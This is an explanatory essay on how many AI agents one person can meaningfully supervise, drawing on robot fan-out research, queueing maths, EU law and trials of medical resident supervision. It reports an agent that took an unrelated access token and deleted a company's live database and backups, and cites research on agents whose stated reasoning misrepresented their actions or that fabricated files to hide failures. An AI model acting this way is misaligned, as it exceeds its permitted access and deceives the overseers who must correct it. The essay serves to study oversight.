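# How many autonomous agents can one human meaningfully supervise?

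## What counts as meaningful supervision of an agent?

Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an AI agent pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or email. A coding agent told that customers cannot log in will open the project's files, look for the fault, change a few lines, run the tests, read the failures, change the lines again and hand back a fix. That may take dozens of steps, and the person who set the task may see none of them. Anthropic says users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

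An agent works while its user does something else, so people soon start a second one. Two to four coding sessions side by side are now typical, and a few people say they run hundreds of agents. Any of those agents can do serious damage. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes what happened on 24 April 2026 to Jeremy Crane, the founder of the car rental platform PocketOS. His coding agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and used it. The deletion erased the company's live database and its backups. Thirty hours later, Crane was still working to restore service.

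Keeping ten agents supplied with work is not very hard. Noticing the one step that deletes the database while nine other agents also need attention is a different task. How many agents a person can supervise in this second sense depends first on how they monitor them.

### Four ways to supervise

The most cautious way to supervise an agent is to approve each action that could matter before the agent takes it. When Anthropic published *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code asked by default before running a command or modifying a file. A supervisor can instead let the agent run, watch its log live, and interrupt when something looks wrong. Another option is to review only the finished result, which for code usually means reading a list of the lines the agent added and removed. The loosest way is to check a sample of completed jobs closely and infer how the rest went.

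The number of agents one person can supervise depends heavily on what counts as supervision, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each agent fixes one bug an hour and asks for approval twelve times per fix, and each request takes a minute to read properly. A supervisor who reads every request can handle five agents. If the supervisor reviews only finished fixes, at ten minutes each, the limit is six. If the supervisor audits one fix in twenty, it is 120. A supervisor who watches live can handle about one agent, because a person can read only one agent's log at a time.

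So the same person with the same agents can "supervise" one, five, six or 120 of them, but the higher numbers involve less oversight of each agent's work. An auditor who checks one fix in twenty never looks at the other nineteen. The timing of the check matters even more. A request for approval would have shown Crane the deletion before it happened. Watching would have worked if Crane had been looking at that moment. With a review of the finished job, or an audit a week later, Crane would have learned of the loss only after it had happened. Reviewing at the end is good supervision when the agent's output is a proposal that changes nothing until somebody accepts it, but not when the agent can take irreversible actions before the review.

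In practice people drift towards the looser methods. According to The Decoder, which reported on an Anthropic study of Claude Code, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users grant it more freedom than that. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, on the same study, describes experienced users as moving from approving each step to letting the agent work and interrupting when something seems off. (The two reports differ on how much more often these users interrupt. The Decoder makes the increase sound small.)

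Anthropic has since moved the default in the same direction. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that most plans would start in a mode that lets the agent work longer on its own, and gave as one reason that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That looks like approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's care as requests pile up, but the figure alone cannot prove it. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a careful reviewer would approve those too. The share of dangerous requests that people approved would settle the question.

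### The test

Supervision of an agent is meaningful when the supervisor can see a serious mistake, recognise it as one, and stop it in time, and when it is known how often they do so.

Each part can fail while the others hold. Even if Crane had seen the deletion command in the agent's log, recognising the danger would have required knowing what was on that volume, and the job was running in a staging environment, where people expect deletions to be harmless. Crane would also have needed a way to halt the agent before the command went through. Stopping it on 24 April would still have revealed very little about how many of the next hundred dangerous actions Crane would catch. A supervisor who catches nine dangerous actions in ten may have the same screen and stop button as one who catches three in ten, so telling them apart requires counting the misses.

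Most of this agrees with the definition in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024), which sets four conditions for effective oversight: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. An overseer has to meet all four, and nothing more is needed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains these conditions in plainer words. Causal power is the ability to influence the system in the ways that matter. Epistemic access is enough knowledge of the system, its state and the possible interventions. Self-control includes keeping one's attention on the job, and fitting intentions means wanting to do it well.

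Seeing and recognising a mistake come under epistemic access, and stopping it comes under causal power. Adding agents strains self-control the most, because every extra agent draws on the same attention. The definition gives little help in deciding how much of each is enough. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that their word "sufficient" is vague, and that the same oversight might count as effective in one setting but not in another. A company that has measured that its reviewers catch 60 percent of bad changes can decide that this rate is enough for typos on a website but not for payroll.

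Being busy with many agents is not enough to pass this test. Someone can spend all day answering questions from twelve agents, and may well get a lot done, without reading any of the commands the agents ran.

A person can be legally responsible for agents without meaningfully supervising them. Smith (2026), in *Your next manager may have three employees and 19 agents. Who's accountable?*, raises the question of accountability for companies, which can put 19 agents under one name on an organisation chart. The law can go further and hold people to account for agents that nobody supervises at all. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, observe that employees in most organisations now use agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge, and argue that harm from such use still falls within what a director ought to know about. They also cite a 2024 Canadian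 case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Someone may have to pay for the mistakes of a thousand agents without having been able to stop any of them.

### What European law requires

The closest thing to a legal standard is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page has the text as amended to July 2026. Companies that provide such systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely with a stop button or similar control. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's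 output.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that human supervisors be able to see what a system is doing, recognise problems and stop it, but it sets no detection rate and no limit on how many systems one person may supervise. The only headcount it sets is a minimum number of people for checking remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

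As of December 2026, these duties do not bind anyone. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the new start dates for the high-risk rules as 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

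Even then, many agents may stay outside the rules. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that an agent is high-risk only if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if it serves one of the listed purposes, such as the administration of justice or access to education. An agent that fixes login bugs would ordinarily meet neither condition.

Gardhouse and colleagues find a second gap in the Act. Providers must design for oversight and tell their customers, whom the Act calls deployers, how to carry it out. Deployers must assign competent people with the authority to act, and must monitor the system. But on their reading, the Act does not clearly oblige deployers to put the provider's oversight measures into practice. This matters for supervision ratios because deployers decide whether an employee looks after three agents or thirty.

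They also consider it naive to assume, as Article 14 does, that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. An automatic kill switch needs somebody to have specified in advance what should trigger it, and a rollback needs a safe state to go back to. PocketOS illustrates the rollback problem, since it lost its backups along with its database.

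### Seeing into the agent's work

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (August 2026), discusses much more fully the doubt about whether a person can follow an agent's behaviour. A "human in the loop" is a person who takes part in an automated system's operation, for instance by approving or correcting what it does. The paper argues that having one is a meaningful safeguard only if that person can "independently see into the loop".

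The word "independently" matters because a user mostly learns what an agent is doing from the agent itself, through its plan, running commentary and closing summary, and any of these can be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' stated reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions, and other research in which agents hid failures by, for example, fabricating files. They also draw on a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. To check the agent's work rather than its account of that work, people who work like this need information that does not come through the agent, such as the raw record of commands or the database itself.

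The raw record is long and dense, and an agent produces it faster than a person can meaningfully review it. Summaries let one person keep up with ten agents, but they are the part of the evidence that the person has least reason to trust.

Mitchell and colleagues also apply Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation" to people who supervise agents over months. The more an automated system does, the less practice its human operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare moment when the system fails. They add that if developers train future agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads fluently, training will favour plans that are easy to skim rather than plans that are right.

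The evidence that supervisors' skills decline is suggestive. Much of what the paper cites on agents specifically is self-reports from developers who found the work mind-numbing, and the brain measurements come from people who used language models to write essays, a rather different task from supervising agents. One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a multi-step plan is already running. That is a real difference, but it doesn't show that practice won't help. Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. The paper agrees that better logs and explanations are necessary, but argues that explanations can also be wrong and that no interface can cure exhaustion.

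Even a fresh and highly skilled supervisor would need independent access, because nobody can catch a false report by reading only the report. Mitchell and colleagues propose no maximum number of agents, but they suggest planting known errors in agents' output and counting how many the supervisor misses. This is one way to get the known rate that the test requires.

### How far apart the current claims are

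Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) told business leaders that they needed a new metric, the "human-agent ratio". A company with too few agents per person misses out on efficiency gains, while too many agents overwhelm people's capacity for judgement, which brings business risk and burnout. Microsoft surveyed 31,000 workers in 31 countries for the report but gave no figure for the ratio, saying only that the right one depends on the task. The one concrete example in Microsoft's *AI at Work* is a data scientist with three agents, one to collect new research, one to help with statistics and one to draft briefs.

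The investor Tunguz, in *How many agents can you manage*, could "barely manage 4" at once. The agents kept asking for clarification and permission, Tunguz lost track of which was doing what, and half of the work was thrown away. Tunguz blamed the tools and was writing with 2026 still ahead, so better tools might well have raised the number since.

*It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) sets the limit at "perhaps fewer than ten" agents. Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book on agents, argues that they need a human in the loop to behave well, and that no person or group could keep track of everything a larger number did. The September 2026 essay calls for outlawing large swarms, citing real incidents, including one in which some 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into the model repository Hugging Face. Those incidents are a good reason to worry about hundreds of agents, but they aren't evidence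 for a limit of ten rather than five or thirty, and Davenport offers no measurements to support the figure.

At the high end is Steve Ancheta, founder of the sales software company Zig.ai. Koetsier (2026) interviewed him for *He runs 100s of AI agents … here's how*, though Koetsier's introduction gives the number as "up to 100, perhaps". Much of the remaining gap between Ancheta's number and Tunguz's four comes from what each of them counts. Tunguz's four agents each came back with questions, whereas Ancheta describes hundreds of specialised agents, for tasks such as copywriting, follow-ups and updating customer records, that work behind what looks to the user like a single agent.

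## How is the number of machines one person can handle calculated?

Tunguz, Davenport and Ancheta base their limits for AI agents on experience or judgement. Robotics researchers have tried to calculate such a limit from measurements, because they wanted one person to run several robots at once. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich proposed a formula in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* that estimates fan-out, the number of robots one person can effectively operate at the same time. Later researchers have built on this formula.

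### The basic formula

A robot usually does well on its own for a while and then runs into trouble. A simple one might drive in a straight line until it meets a rock, and then stop. Its neglect time is how long the operator can leave it alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Its interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again. (Olsen and Goodrich prefer "interaction effort", because most of the work happens in the operator's head, where nobody can time it.)

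A period of neglect and the interaction that follows make up one cycle, and the robot needs attention for only part of the cycle:

share of attention = interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time)

Fan-out is one divided by that share:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose a coding agent can work alone for 20 minutes, after which its supervisor spends 4 minutes reading what it did and telling it what to do next. Each agent needs 4 of the supervisor's minutes in every 24, so one person can handle six agents, a fan-out of 6. The supervisor attends to the first agent from minute 0 to minute 4, the second from minute 4 to minute 8, and so on, finishing with the sixth at minute 24. By then the first agent has worked alone for 20 minutes and needs attention again.

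A car needs steering almost constantly, so its neglect time is close to zero and nobody can drive two at once. A factory robot may run for months after a day of setup, so one person can look after a great many.

A longer neglect time does not always raise fan-out, because it may require more interaction time. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that can work alone for long periods, but only if its operator first describes the world to it in formal logic. Writing the description could take so long that the operator ends up with less free time than before. Similarly, a coding agent that runs for an hour after half an hour of careful instructions has a fan-out of 3, half that of the agent in the example, even though it works alone for three times as long. Neglect time can also rise because a robot performs worse, as when a slower robot takes longer to reach the rock.

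Interaction time is fixed in the formula, but it probably grows as the operator takes on more machines. Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing which robot to help, working out its situation, planning what it should do, and giving the instruction. Choosing gets harder with more robots, and so does remembering what each one was doing. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that the effort of understanding each robot's situation afresh limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are.

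Software can choose which robot the operator looks at, but it doesn't always choose well. It can show each robot in turn, as some security systems do with camera pictures, but then an intruder may come and go while the guard is looking at another door. It can instead start with the robot that seems to need the most help, but if it measures need by lack of progress, it will keep showing the operator a robot with a broken wheel. An agent stuck on a missing password could keep appearing on a supervisor's screen in the same way.

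### Time spent waiting

In the worked example, each agent needs help at exactly the moment the supervisor becomes free. Real machines do not take turns so neatly. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a machine spends waiting for its operator (a UAV is an unmanned aerial vehicle, or drone). Their version of the formula is:

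fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With no waiting, this gives the same answer as before. If each agent in the example also waits 4 minutes per cycle, fan-out falls from 6 to 3.5 (20/8 + 1).

Waiting time consists of the time a drone spends in a queue while the operator is busy with another one and the time before the operator notices that it needs help. Once the operator turns to the drone, the time they take to rebuild their understanding of its situation counts as interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure that part separately because their software recorded which drone a person had selected but not when the person understood the problem.

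The formula was tested on 12 people, most of them with military or pilot experience, who each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. The drones flew themselves, while the operators checked their progress, changed the plan when something unexpected happened and, in most versions, gave the commands to arm and fire. After at least 90 minutes of training, each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13.

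Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue, but 264 seconds when the operator had not realised that they needed attention. The operators were not busy during these unnoticed waits. Some had forgotten to fire at a target and left the drone circling, and others let a drone fly into a danger zone without trying to redirect it. In the busier session, these lapses accounted for 72 percent of all the time drones lost because of their operators, including the time operators spent on decisions.

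When Cummings and Mitchell added the waits to the formula, estimated capacity fell by between 36 and 67 percent, depending on how much help the software gave. It fell least with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Another version predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes to avoid them, but operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones.

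Only three people used each version of the software, so the percentages could easily be different in a larger study. The formula also relies on a waiting time that depends on how many machines the person already has, and Cummings and Mitchell always measured it with four drones. The wait may be much longer with eight. They present the result as an upper limit rather than a prediction, which seems right.

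Someone supervising several coding agents can more easily notice one that stops to ask a question, because the question appears on the screen. An agent that goes wrong without alerting them is more like the drone flying into the danger zone.

### Why a supervisor needs spare time

Utilisation is the share of a supervisor's working time that the machines take up. In the worked example, six agents would bring it to 100 percent, leaving no slack. If one interaction takes 7 minutes instead of 4, every later one starts late, and the supervisor never catches up. Quiet spells don't make up for this, because the supervisor can't use idle time to handle requests that haven't arrived yet.

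Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can be used to calculate how long requests wait for a person's attention. In the simplest standard model, requests arrive at random and one person handles them one at a time. If the person is busy for a share *u* of the time, the average wait is *u*/(1 − *u*) times the length of the average interaction. A request therefore waits an average of one interaction when the person is busy 50 percent of the time, nine at 90 percent, and nineteen at 95 percent. The wait grows so fast because the formula divides by the person's share of spare time, which halves between 90 and 95 percent.

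A person with a fixed set of agents is somewhat better off, because a waiting agent makes no new requests. The table applies the fixed-set version of the model to the worked example. It assumes that runs average 20 minutes and interactions average 4 minutes, that both vary randomly, and that agents do nothing while they wait.

| Agents | Supervisor busy | Average wait per request | Agents working at any moment |
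|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 2.6 minutes | 3.0 |
| 5 | 72% | 4.0 minutes | 3.6 |
| 6 | 81% | 5.7 minutes | 4.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 10.4 minutes | 4.6 |
| 10 | 98% | 16.8 minutes | 4.9 |
| 12 | almost 100% | 24.2 minutes | 5.0 |

Going from four agents to six keeps one more agent working on average, and going from six to twelve adds only one more. With twelve, each request waits longer than the agent's 20-minute run. Someone with twelve agents open would feel very busy but get little more done than someone with six.

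The usual advice is to keep operators busy less than about 70 percent of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance got significantly worse beyond that point. In one of them, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to new targets. With 16 missiles, people did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that 70 percent busy time was a valid threshold for predicting such a decline.

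In the worked example, each agent takes up a sixth of the supervisor's time, so a 70 percent cap allows 4.2 agents, or 4 in practice. The waiting-time formula gives a similar result, 3.5, but this is partly luck because the 4 minutes of waiting was invented.

The limit of 70% utilisation is approximate. Nothing in the mathematics changes suddenly at that point, and a team that can tolerate long waits could go higher. But the figure is evidence that people perform worse when they are too busy, which adds to the delays that even a tireless supervisor would cause. Very low utilisation is also a problem because bored operators stop paying attention, so giving someone a single agent that needs help once a day would not guarantee good supervision.

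### What happened when people ran simulated robots

*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) tested the basic formula with a search game. Players moved simulated robots through a maze to find ten targets, and could see only the parts that a robot had already visited. There were three kinds of robot, all with the same controls. The simplest headed straight for its goal and stopped at the first obstacle. A better one bounced off obstacles and kept trying to get closer. The best could see a short distance around itself and plan a route.

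Each player had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and Olsen and Wood defined fan-out as the average number moving at any moment. Early paid volunteers often made little effort, so the main tests were races between eight people for cash prizes, which produced much higher fan-outs. The table gives the average fan-outs from three of these competitions. In the last column, the maze had as many obstacles as in the first but was too big for the screen, so players had to scroll.

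| Robot | Many obstacles | Fewer obstacles | Many obstacles, small screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plans a route | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

Using the same controls, similar operators could keep between one and nine robots moving, depending on how intelligent the robots were and how hard the maze was. Likewise, the number of agents a person can run on easy, well-defined jobs will not apply to difficult ones, even if the agents are identical.

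Speed also affected fan-out. When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the simplest robots, fan-out fell from 2.54 to 0.89, which means players could not keep even one robot going all the time. A faster robot reaches the next obstacle sooner, so it needs help sooner. The same may apply to AI agents, which work much faster than their supervisors.

Olsen and Wood's average fan-out values range from 0.89 to 9.09, and no single number summarizes them, but later work sometimes credits their study with a more definite result. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014) describes it as finding a "fanout plateau" of about eight robots, beyond which extra robots add little. Olsen and Wood report no plateau at eight. They discuss a plateau as one possible way to measure fan-out, but set the method aside because it needed too many trials.

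The experiment supports the formula only roughly. Olsen and Wood could not time people's thoughts, so they calculated the effort per interaction from the fan-out and how long each robot stayed active. If the formula is right, that effort should be the same for all three kinds of robot, because the controls were the same. In the first two competitions it was the same, within statistical error. On the small screen, the simplest robot needed more effort than the others. The effort for the bouncing robot also drifted down at higher speeds, perhaps because fewer robots were moving and players had fewer situations to keep in mind.

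The researchers first measured neglect time by leaving robots alone in a maze and seeing how long they kept making progress. The results were far too high to fit the formula. Video showed players stepping in early, because they saw a dead end coming or did not trust the robot to sort out a problem. A test of how long an agent can work without help may similarly overestimate how long a careful supervisor would leave it alone.

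Researchers can also calculate fan-out from an experiment with a single robot, since it is one divided by the share of a person's attention that the robot takes. *Plan or not* (2014) reports such an experiment, using a simulated search-and-rescue mission. Nineteen volunteers each had 20 minutes to guide one robot through a damaged office building and report casualties in as many rooms as possible, while also solving puzzles. Some had a robot that planned its own route and carried on if the person did not respond within 10 seconds. The others had a robot that waited for instructions after every step.

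The fan-out was 2.30 with the planning robot and 1.66 with the other robot, which means the planning robot took up about 43 percent of a person's time and the other about 60 percent. Teams with the planning robot also reported more rooms and did better on the puzzles, but the volunteers did not rate their mental workload as lower.

Nobody in the study ran two robots. The figure of 2.30 is based on the assumptions that a second robot would need no more attention than the first and that switching between them would need none. Olsen and Goodrich doubted this. The figure is better evidence that planning frees attention than that one person could handle two such robots.

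### One person and a hundred robots

Between 2017 and 2021, the US military research agency DARPA tested swarms much larger than any of these numbers. In the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, each of the two teams had one person command well over a hundred vehicles.

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* The swarm commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the training town, with small drones and wheeled robots moving through it. The mission was to gather information about buildings, find a high-value target and secure it, while simulated enemies disabled vehicles. On the main days of data collection, the swarm had 81 to 93 physical vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones.

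The researchers estimated the commander's workload about every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. Of the 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2 percent counted as overload, or about half an hour in 17 hours of command. The commander crossed the overload threshold often but briefly, and still completed the missions.

This is strong evidence that one person can command a hundred robots in the field, but weaker evidence about how hard the job was. There were only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. More seriously, the researchers could not measure visual workload because their eye tracker did not fit under the headset, so they used an average value from a model of a different task. Vision may well have been the most overloaded sense for someone watching a hundred vehicles in virtual reality, so the true share of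 overload could be higher than 3.2 percent.

The fan-out formula is meant for robots that each need separate attention, so it would not have predicted that one person could handle a hundred. The commander in this exercise mostly dealt with groups. When the commander ordered a survey of a building, software picked suitable vehicles nearby, and each vehicle then found its own way. Drones with low batteries flew home, and others could take their place. In a news release from Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it.

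Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, describe the other team's system, with which one user controlled 174 vehicles. They explain how this was possible by looking at how the operator's work grows as robots are added. If every robot needs its own instructions, twice as many robots mean twice the work. The work grows even faster if the operator has to coordinate the robots, for example by switching between two that are pushing the same box. If one order serves the whole group, the work hardly grows at all. Taranta and colleagues cite earlier research in which one operator could command between eight and twelve robots, and conclude that going far beyond this means giving up direct control of individual robots.

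Becker and colleagues tested an extreme case with an online game in which players steered up to 500 simulated robots. Every robot received the same command, so players moved them as a group. In one experiment, players who saw only the group's average position and spread finished faster than players who saw every robot. That makes sense for moving a group, but the average and spread would be a poor way to find one robot that was doing something wrong.

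The single commander also had help. In the exercise that Adams and colleagues studied, other people watched for safety problems in the field and changed batteries. Taranta and colleagues divided the work among five roles. A commander made the plan, an operator turned it into orders for the swarm, and an engineer watched the network and diagnosed faulty robots. A field officer and support staff launched, recovered and repaired the vehicles. Taranta and colleagues chose these roles partly by finding out how much one person could handle without being overloaded. The ratio of 174 to 1 is therefore correct for the person giving orders, but mostly other people spotted the malfunctioning robots.

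One person can plausibly direct Ancheta's hundreds of agents behind what looks like a single agent if each order goes to a whole group. But the DARPA exercises give no reason to think that the same person would notice when one of the agents went wrong.

### Cars and drones in everyday use

Driverless taxis are the closest everyday equivalent of an agent that works alone and sometimes needs human help. When a car can't resolve a situation, such as a blocked street, it contacts a remote assistant, who looks through its cameras and answers a question or suggests a path.

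The robotaxi company Cruise said in November 2023 that its cars were receiving remote help 2 to 4 percent of the time, and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. For that rate of help, the formula gives a fan-out of 25 to 50, which a 70 percent cap reduces to between 17 and 35. Cruise's staffing was near the cautious end of that range, as one would expect when a waiting car may be blocking a road.

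Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, reported a higher ratio in February 2026, with about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per assistant. Not all of those cars are on the road at once, so the number of moving cars per assistant is lower.

These assistants respond to requests for help rather than watching 20 or 43 cars for mistakes. If the software misjudges a car's surroundings and detects no problem, the car may never request help, and adding assistants would not change that.

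Drone rules have been much more cautious. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2016 rules for small drones allow a pilot to fly only one at a time unless the agency grants a waiver. Cummings and Mitchell wrote in 2008 that each military drone still needed several people, even though operators in simulations had controlled as many as 12. The gap is partly due to the consequences of mistakes, since an operator whose simulated drone flies into a danger zone loses only points.

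### Machines kept working, mistakes caught

Fan-out is the number of machines a person can keep working at an acceptable level. The result depends on how "acceptable" is defined, and researchers usually choose something they can observe immediately, such as whether a robot is moving. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot may be getting closer to its target very quickly, and so score well on an immediate measure of progress, while driving into a dead end.

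An agent can look productive while doing something disastrous. If Crane's agent at PocketOS had stopped to ask for help, its neglect time would have ended and its fan-out would have fallen. Because it kept working without its supervisor, anyone measuring fan-out would have counted it as a success until it deleted the database.

The search-and-rescue study has a milder version of the same problem. The planning robot acted on its own whenever the person failed to respond within 10 seconds, which happened increasingly often until near the end of the session. Some volunteers may have checked the robot's plan and seen no reason to interfere, while others may have been looking at their puzzles. Either way, they spent less time on the robot, which raised its fan-out.

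One could repair the formula by redefining neglect time as the longest a supervisor can look away before a serious mistake becomes impossible to undo. Suppose this is 5 minutes rather than 20 for the agent in the worked example. With 4 minutes per check, fan-out drops from 6 to 5/4 + 1, or 2.25, so the supervisor can handle two agents. But the formula has no term for what a shorter check misses, so if the supervisor cuts each check to one minute, it gives six agents again.

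## Do patients fare better when trainee doctors are supervised more closely?

Senior doctors supervise trainees more closely in some cases than in others, and hospitals record what happens to the patients, which provides some evidence of what a less thorough check misses. A resident is a doctor who has finished medical school and is training in a specialty. An attending (a consultant in Britain) is the senior doctor responsible for the resident's work.

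Residents are a reasonable comparison for AI agents because they do skilled work for long stretches without anyone watching, and they usually do it well, but their rare mistakes can kill patients.

### Levels of supervision

The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) sets the rules for residency programmes in the United States. ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency) including FAQs* (2026) divides supervision into three levels:

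- **Direct supervision:** the attending is in the room for the key parts of the resident's work with the patient, or follows it live through a video link or similar technology.
- **Indirect supervision:** the attending is not watching, but is immediately available to give guidance and can come to supervise directly.
- **Oversight:** the attending reviews the resident's work afterwards and gives feedback.

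Direct supervision is like watching an agent's log live, and oversight is like reviewing its finished work. Someone who lets several agents run and answers their questions is supervising indirectly. As with driverless taxis, indirect supervision works only if the resident or agent detects a problem and asks for help.

Programmes must base the level of supervision on the resident's training and ability, and on how complex and urgent the patient's condition is. First-year residents start under direct supervision and gain independence as senior staff assess their skills. A resident might therefore treat one patient alone and another with an attending in the room. ACGME also requires attendings to work with the same residents for long enough to judge what they can do. Its common supervision rules set no maximum number of residents per attending, though individual specialties can add their own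 requirements.

### A trial on hospital rounds

Attendings tend to supervise more closely when a patient is very ill, which makes it hard to tell whether their presence helps. A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance decides who gets closer supervision. *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety* (Finn, Metlay and Chang, 2018) describes a nine-month trial on the general medical wards of a large teaching hospital. The hospital was Massachusetts General in Boston, according to Ciarkowski, a hospital doctor who summarised the trial for colleagues.

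Twenty-two attendings each provided both standard and increased supervision, in random order, so a few unusually good attendings could not skew the result. Under increased supervision, the attending joined the residents' morning rounds on patients already in hospital. Under standard supervision, the residents did those rounds without the attending, who met them later in the day to discuss the patients. The researchers counted medical errors among 1,259 patients, who spent a total of 5,772 days in hospital.

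There were 107.6 errors per 1,000 patient-days under standard supervision and 91.1 under increased supervision, which is 15 percent lower. The P value was 0.21, meaning that if joining rounds made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 21 percent of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only when that figure is below 5 percent.

Ciarkowski concluded that having the attending on rounds does not improve patient safety. That conclusion is too strong, because the trial was too imprecise to rule out a worthwhile benefit. A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that the true effect could be anywhere from about 35 percent fewer errors to 11 percent more. If having the attending on rounds cut errors by 15 percent, or roughly one error fewer for every 13 patients, a trial with this precision would reach statistical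 significance only about a quarter of the time.

In both groups, an attending was available and Finn and colleagues had attendings directly supervise new admissions, so the trial did not compare supervised residents with unsupervised ones. A new patient's diagnosis and first treatment are often the riskiest decisions of the stay, so the trial tested extra supervision after much of the most important checking had already happened. As Ciarkowski notes, it also took place at a single hospital, in a programme that emphasises residents' autonomy. Residents who are used to working independently may need an attending on rounds less than others do.

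The attending's presence had some drawbacks. Interns (first-year residents) spoke for an average of 55 minutes during rounds with an attending present, compared with 64 minutes otherwise. Only 72 percent of interns felt autonomous with an attending present, compared with 91 percent otherwise. Among more senior residents, the figures were 58 and 97 percent. Interns also felt less efficient with an attending present, although discussing established patients took an average of 202 minutes either way.

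Losing autonomy matters for residents because they have to learn to work alone. It matters much less for an AI agent, so a small gain in safety that doesn't justify closer supervision in a training hospital might justify it for an agent.

Attendings rated the quality of care higher when they joined rounds. They may have been right, but the error counts can't confirm it.

### What earlier studies found

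Earlier research was more favourable to close supervision. In a 2012 review, Farnan and colleagues searched the literature from 1966 to 2010 and found 24 studies with a control group, in specialties including surgery, anaesthesia, psychiatry and emergency medicine. The studies mostly linked closer supervision to better results for patients or better education for trainees.

Many of the studies were small, and many did not assign supervision at random. They also lacked objective measures of how much supervision residents received, so "closer" supervision in one study may have been ordinary practice in another. The overall result counts educational benefits as well as medical ones, which makes it look stronger than the evidence on patients alone. Still, these studies don't contradict the Boston trial, because closer supervision could help modestly and a trial of that size could easily miss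 the effect.

van der Leeuw, Lombarts and colleagues (2012), in *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes*, reviewed 97 studies, of which 43 compared residents' patients with those of senior doctors. In 31 of the 43 there was no statistically significant difference, although residents took longer to operate in 12 of those. Two studies found worse outcomes when residents worked without supervision. This is good evidence that supervised residents can provide safe care, but it doesn't show how much supervision they need.

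### How long a resident can work alone

*Association between independent practice time and patient outcomes in the emergency department* (Chen, Ko and colleagues, 2023) used the records of 258,738 emergency visits to three hospitals in Taiwan. It measured supervision by the time between a resident's first order for a patient and an attending's first change or note. The median was 35 minutes.

The table shows how patients fared. The percentages are for patients whom the hospital sent home. The odds compare each group with patients whose resident worked alone for less than 30 minutes, and are adjusted for differences such as age, vital signs and existing illnesses.

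| Time before the attending stepped in | Came back within 72 hours | Odds of coming back | Odds of dying within 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 3.2% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 3.2% | 1.03 | 0.67 |
| 120 to 210 minutes | 3.7% | 1.11 | 0.26 |
| Over 210 minutes | 4.3% | 1.26 | 0.32 |

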